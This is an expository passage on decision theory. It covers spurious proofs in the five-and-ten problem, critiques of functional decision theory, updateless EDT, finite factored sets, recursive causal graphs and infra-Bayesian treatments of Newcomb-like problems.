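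The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. If the program has long enough to search, it always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate. Let P be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

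1. If P has a proof, the program will find it and take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
3. The proof system can check these two steps, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.

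Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake. The program takes the $5 because it has proved P, and taking the $5 makes P true, so further thought would not correct the choice.

An agent with the right graph would avoid the trap, since do(F = $10) leads to $10. It is harder to get the same result when no one else supplies the arrows. One could have the program search for proofs about what each bill brings, starting with short ones, and act on the first it finds. It then takes the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But if the world's code is harder to analyse, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, and the program may find the spurious one first.

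Soares and Fallenstein describe a more reliable search. Their program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. Here it finds that taking the $10 brings $10. A proof that the program won't take some act can't make it choose a worse act. Such a proof would trivially imply that the act leads to the best outcome, so the program would take it. The proof system would then have proved something false, which a sound system can't do.

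This protection works only when the program is assessing its own options. If another program always picks the worst of three options, the search can prove that it never picks the middle one, and so may conclude that picking the middle one would lead to the best outcome. The method also requires an idealised device that can tell whether a proof exists, and it has trouble with chance events, where no act provably leads to one outcome.

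Another suggestion is that a real agent is never quite certain what it will do, since its hardware could fail. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which an EDT agent almost always takes $1 instead of $100. She takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has disturbed her brain, and then she has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. Taking the $100 is therefore evidence of a net loss of $900, so she keeps taking the $1. Her uncertainty lets her calculate an expected payoff for taking the $100, but the calculation assumes a cosmic ray strike that wouldn't be involved if she simply chose the $100.

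Demski and Garrabrant also consider agents that occasionally try each act at random. Over many similar games, such an agent would learn that the $10 bill is worth more. But it learns the results of acting unpredictably, which may differ from the results of acting that way as a rule. In their example, someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a random theft, which could then be profitable, but would never hire someone who stole as a matter of policy.

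### Who draws the arrows?

To draw the logical graph for the twins, someone has to recognise that they run the same function. This is easy if their code is identical. But Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in a program that is written in another language or deliberately scrambled.

The answer also depends on how finely we describe the function. Suppose one twin is in a blue room and the other in a green room, and both programs receive the wall colour as an input. They are then computing the function for different inputs, so the outputs don't mathematically have to match. An FDT agent would want to ignore the colour, but to do so she must already know that it makes no difference to the decision.

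Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that "logical control" is complete over exact copies and drops sharply as agents become less alike, but they leave open how this would work. The noise variable in the 80% example does not settle the question, because Soares and Fallenstein stipulated that the opponent consults the agent's function. Two people with the same upbringing might also agree 80% of the time without either modelling the other.

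Logical arrows can have unclear directions too. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game in which a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The program can simulate the person perfectly. She can't simulate it, but she knows how well it predicts, so she writes 9. The program foresees this and writes 1.

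The program treats her number as given and responds to it, while she chooses her number because of how the program will respond. If the program could treat her number as depending on its own policy, it might refuse to settle for 1, and she might foresee that. A single node F can represent the twins because they share one function. Two different functions that each take account of the other would need arrows in both directions, and the loop between Ann's and Bob's rules would reappear as a loop between mathematical facts.

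Even where the right arrows seem obvious, no experiment can confirm them at present. To test a physical arrow, a researcher sets the first variable to different values and watches the second. A function's actual output is the only one it ever returns, so the researcher has no second value to try. Giving both twins new code would change which function they run, not what the old function returns. MacDermott and colleagues call the lack of such a test an "epistemic problem" for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that finding these dependences from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

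In practice, knowing how a predictor works often helps in deciding whether to draw an arrow from F to the prediction. If the predictor runs the agent's code, there should be an arrow, and if it looks only at her age and schooling, there probably should not. But this decision then depends mostly on physical facts about the predictor, and the logical arrow records a judgement about them.

### Do FDT agents do better?

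Schwarz would still reject FDT's advice even if the right graph were available. In one of his cases, a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz finds this absurd, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the threat has arrived.

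Yudkowsky and Soares defend the same advice with larger sums. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage, and threatens only people she expects to pay. Someone who would pay loses $1,000. People who would refuse lose an average of $900 if she mistakenly threatens 9 in 10,000 of them. So refusing is cheaper on average if her error rate is below one in a thousand, even though the refusers she does threaten each lose $999,000 more than they would by paying. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

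He does dispute the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have actually received the threat, those who pay do better. Yudkowsky and Soares count everyone who might have received it, and claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends on how she behaves in that problem, not on how she reasons. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, a game might punish anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent would. The outcome would depend only on what people do, but FDT agents would always lose, and others might win.

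Another of Schwarz's cases challenges the logical arrows. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. CDT recommends against it because his choice can't affect his birth, and he has a better life if he follows CDT. A defender of FDT could reply that families who follow FDT continue and those who follow CDT may not. But that reply counts the father's choice as part of what the son is deciding, which Schwarz denies.

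Schwarz suggests that agents could get most of the benefits by caring about different things. If each twin valued the other's payoff as much as her own, cooperating would be worth 3 + p to her and defecting 2 + p, so CDT would recommend cooperation. Similarly, an agent with a vengeful streak would refuse to pay blackmailers. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to become common among computer programs, which are easier to copy and predict than people. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, written to understand why academic decision theorists and the theory's supporters disagree, is also mostly negative.

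Some critics object that FDT agents are deluded because they act as if they could control mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that in a deterministic world, a CDT agent can't perform any act except the one she will perform, so she too compares options that can't all happen. Neither theory therefore has an advantage over the other on control. But CDT's hypothetical acts correspond to interventions a researcher could make, such as guiding the player's hand after the predictor has left, while no possible intervention corresponds to changing a function's output.

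### Conditioning on the rule instead

MacDermott and colleagues suggested replacing FDT with updateless EDT, which needs no logical arrows because it only compares how agents with each decision rule have fared. Identical programs paired with each other get 2 if their rule is to cooperate and 1 if it is to defect. In the termite problem, homeowners who would pay have termites as often as those who would refuse, but those who would pay also lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound, so refusing is the better rule.

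Updateless EDT and FDT could differ if a hidden trait influenced the rule itself. Suppose potassium deficiency led people to adopt a rule of eating bananas. The records would then show more migraines among people with that rule. Under updateless EDT, Cheryl should avoid the rule, while under FDT she should still eat bananas. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as a minor drawback, because philosophers already question whether problems of this kind are well defined.

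Using records also requires judging which past agents are similar enough to count, and this resembles the judgement needed to draw the logical arrows. And an agent has to be unsure which rule she follows before she can compare rules, because if she is certain, every other rule has probability zero for her and she can't condition on it.

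## What has been proposed in place of a fixed causal graph?

FDT keeps the causal graph and adds logical variables to it. Cyclic causal models let the arrows form loops, and reflective oracles make the loops consistent by answering some questions at random. Other approaches change the representation more deeply. One starts without a list of variables, another separates an agent's model of the future from the future itself, and a third lets a graph contain copies of its own parts. None of these three has yet produced a new decision rule, but a fourth, infra-Bayesianism, has done so by replacing the single probability distribution with a set of them.

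### Starting from possible worlds

A causal graph needs a list of variables chosen in advance. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts instead with a finite set of possible worlds. A variable is any way of sorting the worlds into groups. A factorisation is a set of variables, called factors, such that picking one value for each factor always picks out exactly one world. A finite factored set is a finite set of worlds together with a factorisation. The factors act like the independent noise terms in a structural causal model, because together they determine every other variable.

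The smallest useful example has two bits and four worlds (00, 01, 10 and 11). Let X be the first bit, Y the second, and V their exclusive-or, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. X and Y form a factorisation. X and V form another, because the first bit and whether the second differs from it together determine both bits, and Y and V form a third for the same reason.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors from which one can compute it. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. If the factors are X and V, they are orthogonal, and both come before Y because Y's history contains both. If the factors are instead X and Y, both come before V.

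Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. This makes it possible to work backwards from data to time order. Suppose that X is a bit that someone sends down a noisy line, which flips one bit in five, and Y is the bit that arrives. If the sender sends a 1 on 60% of occasions, the four worlds have these probabilities:

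| | 0 arrives | 1 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **0 sent** | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| **1 sent** | 0.12 | 0.48 |

An analyst who sees only the numbers finds that X and V are independent, while X and Y are not, and nor are Y and V. If she takes the one independence as a sign of orthogonality, she can work out the order:

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's history or V's.
2. X and V share no factors, so X's whole history lies within Y's. By the same argument, so does V's.
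3. V varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X comes before Y.

She has found that the bit was sent before it arrived. A causal graph with only X and Y would fit the same numbers with the arrow pointing either way. Someone who thought of adding V could draw X → Y ← V and reach the same answer, but Garrabrant's method doesn't depend on anyone thinking of V, because it considers every variable definable on the worlds.

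Putting all those variables into one graph would fail because many of them are functions of each other. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows the difficulty with an average, such as the temperature of a gas. Let E be the energies of all the particles, T the temperature they determine, and R the reading on an imperfect thermometer. Once T is known, E gives no further information about R. E also fixes T, so R gives no further information about T once E is known. The rules for reading independence off a graph would then imply that R is independent of both E and T, which is false. No graph of these three variables can therefore show all their independences correctly. A factored set can, because histories don't follow the rule that leads to this false conclusion.

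The method has its own trouble when both bits come from exactly fair coins. Each world then has probability 1/4, and any two of X, Y and V are independent. The three pairs can't all be orthogonal, because by the first two steps above X would then have no history, which is impossible because X varies. The data fit each of the three factorisations equally well, so they don't determine which pair of variables came first.

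Garrabrant and colleagues regard some of these independences as accidents of the exact probabilities. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, X and V become dependent, while X and Y stay independent. (They bias the first coin, but that would make Y and V dependent instead.) This answer works for coins, since a coin can be biased. It helps less with mathematical facts, where Garrabrant had hoped to use the method to find the kind of logical arrows that FDT needs. Someone who hasn't worked out the answers to two unrelated yes-or-no questions may well give each combination of answers a probability of about a quarter, and Garrabrant calls this case a major obstacle. It is also unknown whether a program could always determine if a given time order follows from a list of independences.

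### Straightening out the loops

In *Saving Time* (2021), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Garrabrant explains why he wants a new account of time. In Newcomb's problem, he wants to think of the decision as coming before the predictor fills the box, although it physically comes afterwards. When two FairBots cooperate because each proves that the other will, each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's.

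He hopes to remove such loops by distinguishing rough descriptions from detailed ones. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the act would come first, then the filling of the box, then the act in full physical detail. An ordinary graph reverses this order, with an arrow from the detailed act to the rough description, because the details determine the description. In a factored set, a rough description can never come later than the detailed one, since any factors that are enough to compute the details are also enough to compute the rough description.

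This allows the choice to come before the forecast, as he wants, but doesn't show that it does. The factors could be the player's disposition, the predictor's random errors and the way she moves her hands. If her disposition alone settles how many boxes she takes, it is the only factor in the history of her choice. The forecast depends on both her disposition and the errors, so the choice comes before it. A causalist would add a fourth factor for a last-minute change of mind. The choice would then depend on that factor and the forecast on the errors, while both still depended on her disposition, so neither would come first. The old dispute about whether her decision rule can change after the predictor has examined her thus becomes a dispute about which factors to include.

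Garrabrant derives a useful definition of observation. An agent observes an event if her choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, in the worlds where it doesn't happen, to everything she cares about. The umbrella seller's choice of a rainy-day price meets both conditions, because it doesn't affect the weather and makes no difference on dry days. In Transparent Newcomb, the player's response to a full box fails the first condition, because it affects whether the box is full.

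The second condition fails in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. Her choice on heads doesn't influence the coin, but what she receives on tails depends on it. So even after she sees heads, she can't safely ignore the worlds where the coin lands tails.

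He also defines when it makes sense to ask what would have happened if a variable had been different. The question is clear if the variable's value fixes every factor in its history. With the noisy line, "What if the sender had sent a 1?" is clear, but "What if a 1 had arrived?" is not, because either the sender or the noise could have been different. "What if I had taken one box?" is also unclear if the act depends on both a disposition and a change of mind, because changing the disposition would change the forecast, while changing only the player's mind would not.

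Garrabrant later described CDT and EDT as two answers to what an agent should imagine changing, and argued that neither is right and that the correct answer depends on the details of how the agent thinks. This explains the disagreement more than it resolves it. The 2024 work is about independence and abstraction, and nobody seems to have since built a decision theory on factored sets.

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) also moves away from interventions. It puts the actual world and an imagined alternative into one joint probability distribution and leaves the modeller to specify how much the two have in common.

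### Acting on a model of the consequences

The AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) illustrates the loops with chess. My guess about your next move influences my move, which then influences your next move. This looks circular only if one treats my guess about your move as the move itself.

The researcher John Wentworth has proposed giving the agent's model its own node in the graph. In his example, an agent can invest any amount up to $1. Suppose the investment pays back double. The agent's act A depends on a model M of how the payout B depends on A, so the arrows are M → A, M → B and A → B. No arrow runs from the payout back to the act, so the graph has no cycle.

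An agent who maximises her gain invests the full dollar. A machine that has no model and always invests a dollar does the same, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching. If an intervention fixes the payout at $2 whatever the investment, the machine still invests $1, but the agent invests nothing because she will get the $2 anyway.

One objection to this proposal is that M stands for both how the payout actually works and what the agent believes about it. If someone fixes the payout secretly, the agent keeps investing her dollar, as the machine does. Wentworth answers that idealised game theory assumes the two coincide, since everyone knows the rules and everyone's strategies. Where they differ, he thinks the system can no longer be described as an ideal agent.

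Like the graphs of announced interventions in games, this leaves out how the agent learns of a change. An analyst can split M into a mechanism and a belief, as in the subjective MAIDs, but must then say what keeps the belief accurate. Splitting M also doesn't remove every loop between two agents. If two chess players each have a complete model of the other, each model has to include the other player's model, so the loop reappears inside the models.

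Wentworth's graph drops the assumption that an act depends only on earlier events and not on the mechanisms of later ones. It doesn't supply a new rule for choosing. The agent predicts consequences with an ordinary causal graph. If she does this by intervening on her own act, she is following causal decision theory.

### Graphs that repeat themselves

Another of Wentworth's proposals drops the requirement of a fixed, finite list of nodes. A computer program can call itself, as when it calculates a factorial with the rules f(n) = n × f(n − 1) and f(0) = 1. To find f(5), it has to find f(4), which requires f(3), and so on. Each call does the same calculations, so the causal graph is a chain of identical pieces. We can describe the graph by drawing one piece and saying how the pieces connect, even if the chain is infinite.

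Interventions work as usual. The program normally returns 120 for f(5). If someone intervenes to change the result of f(3) from 6 to 11, f(4) becomes 44 and f(5) becomes 220. This supposition concerns only one physical calculation, and an engineer could carry it out, although it sounds like the mathematical falsehoods that FDT has to consider.

The representation suits programs that simulate each other. One repeating graph can describe all the chains of runs that Oesterheld's program may start, however long they are. But it can't determine what two programs will do if they always run each other, because their endless chain is consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

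The graph of two identical agents contains the same piece twice, but it doesn't specify whether a choice changes one copy, as in causal decision theory, or the shared pattern wherever it occurs, as in functional decision theory, so it doesn't determine what the agents should do. It is also an open question how to learn such graphs from data, because standard methods don't look for repeated parts.

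### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole environment. The podcast AXRP (2021) presents it as a way to deal with environments that may also simulate the agent and reward or punish it for what it would do later.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions, and the agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set under which that policy does worst. If the umbrella seller knows only that between 30% and 70% of days are rainy, he values his usual pricing rule at 3.06 euros per passer-by, which is what the rule earns if 30% of days are rainy.

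To represent a predictor, the modeller includes one environment for each policy the predictor might have foreseen. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* explains that the agent should consider only the pairs of policy and environment in which the foreseen policy matches the actual one. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* achieves this by treating a mismatch as a logical contradiction. If the agent does something the predictor didn't foresee, that branch ends and adds nothing to the expected loss. The agent ignores the branch because it judges each policy by its greatest expected loss.

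In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000:

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 0 | Contradiction, counts as 0 | 0 |
| **Take both** | Contradiction, counts as 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. If it plays repeatedly and this hypothesis is among those it considers, it must learn to take one box to do well in the long run.

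A mismatch may also remove only part of a hypothesis. In the termite problem, suppose the chance of termites is 1%, the damage is a loss of 1, and paying the $1,000 is a loss of 0.001. A homeowner who would pay has a worst-case loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099, which occurs when the predictor has foreseen this. A homeowner who would refuse has a loss of 0.01 if the predictor foresaw it. If the predictor wrongly foresaw that she would pay, he sends a letter whenever the house is sound, and her refusal contradicts his forecast. This removes the cases without termites, and the termite cases again contribute 0.01. Refusing is therefore better. In counterfactual mugging, the method recommends paying, unlike CDT and EDT.

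It fails in the version of Transparent Newcomb where the predictor forecasts how the player would respond to a full box. Suppose she would take one box if she saw it full and both if she saw it empty. In the worst case, the predictor predicts that she would take both whatever she saw. He therefore leaves the box empty, and she takes both, as he predicted. His forecast about a full box was wrong, but she never sees a full box, so nothing contradicts it.

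With a loss of 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing, the four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Loss if the predictor is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| One box whatever she sees | 0 | 1 |
| One box if full, both if empty | 0 | 0.999 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | 1 | 1 |
| Both whatever she sees | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The second and fourth policies tie, although the second makes the agent a millionaire and the fourth earns her $1,000. She learns to expect an empty box, so she has no reason to prefer either response to a full one.

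*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* identifies a condition, called pseudocausality, that this problem violates. Roughly, the condition fails when a worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that the worse policy prevents. Here, someone who would take both boxes never sees a full box, which is the only situation where her policy differs from the best one. If a problem meets the condition, the method's recommendations approach the best policy as the agent gives more weight to future rounds.

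A little noise can fix the failure over many rounds. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when he foresees that the player will take both. If she takes only that box whenever it is full, she contradicts the hypothesis that he always expects her to take both. After 500 rounds, that hypothesis keeps only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its weight, or less than 1%. Her worst-case loss approaches the loss from always receiving the million, so the second policy wins. In a single round, the two policies still tie despite the noise.

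Defenders of the method doubt that an agent should be expected to succeed without the noise, because it would have to prepare a response to something that, on its own assumptions, could never happen. But the player who would leave the $1,000 behind does see a full box, because of that response. An agent using a later variant, infra-Bayesian physicalism, would take one box in repeated play of this version, but it may fail in other problems. In one, the agent presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. An agent using the variant may take both boxes, because it treats an agent that pressed the other button as somebody else, whose choice it can't predict.

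The method's recommendations are close to FDT's, and unlike FDT, it can run as code in a learning agent. It drops both the single probability distribution and the assumption that the environment responds only to acts. It doesn't rebut the causalist argument for two-boxing, because that argument relies on the case where the agent takes both boxes after the predictor foresaw one, and the modeller has already declared that case contradictory.
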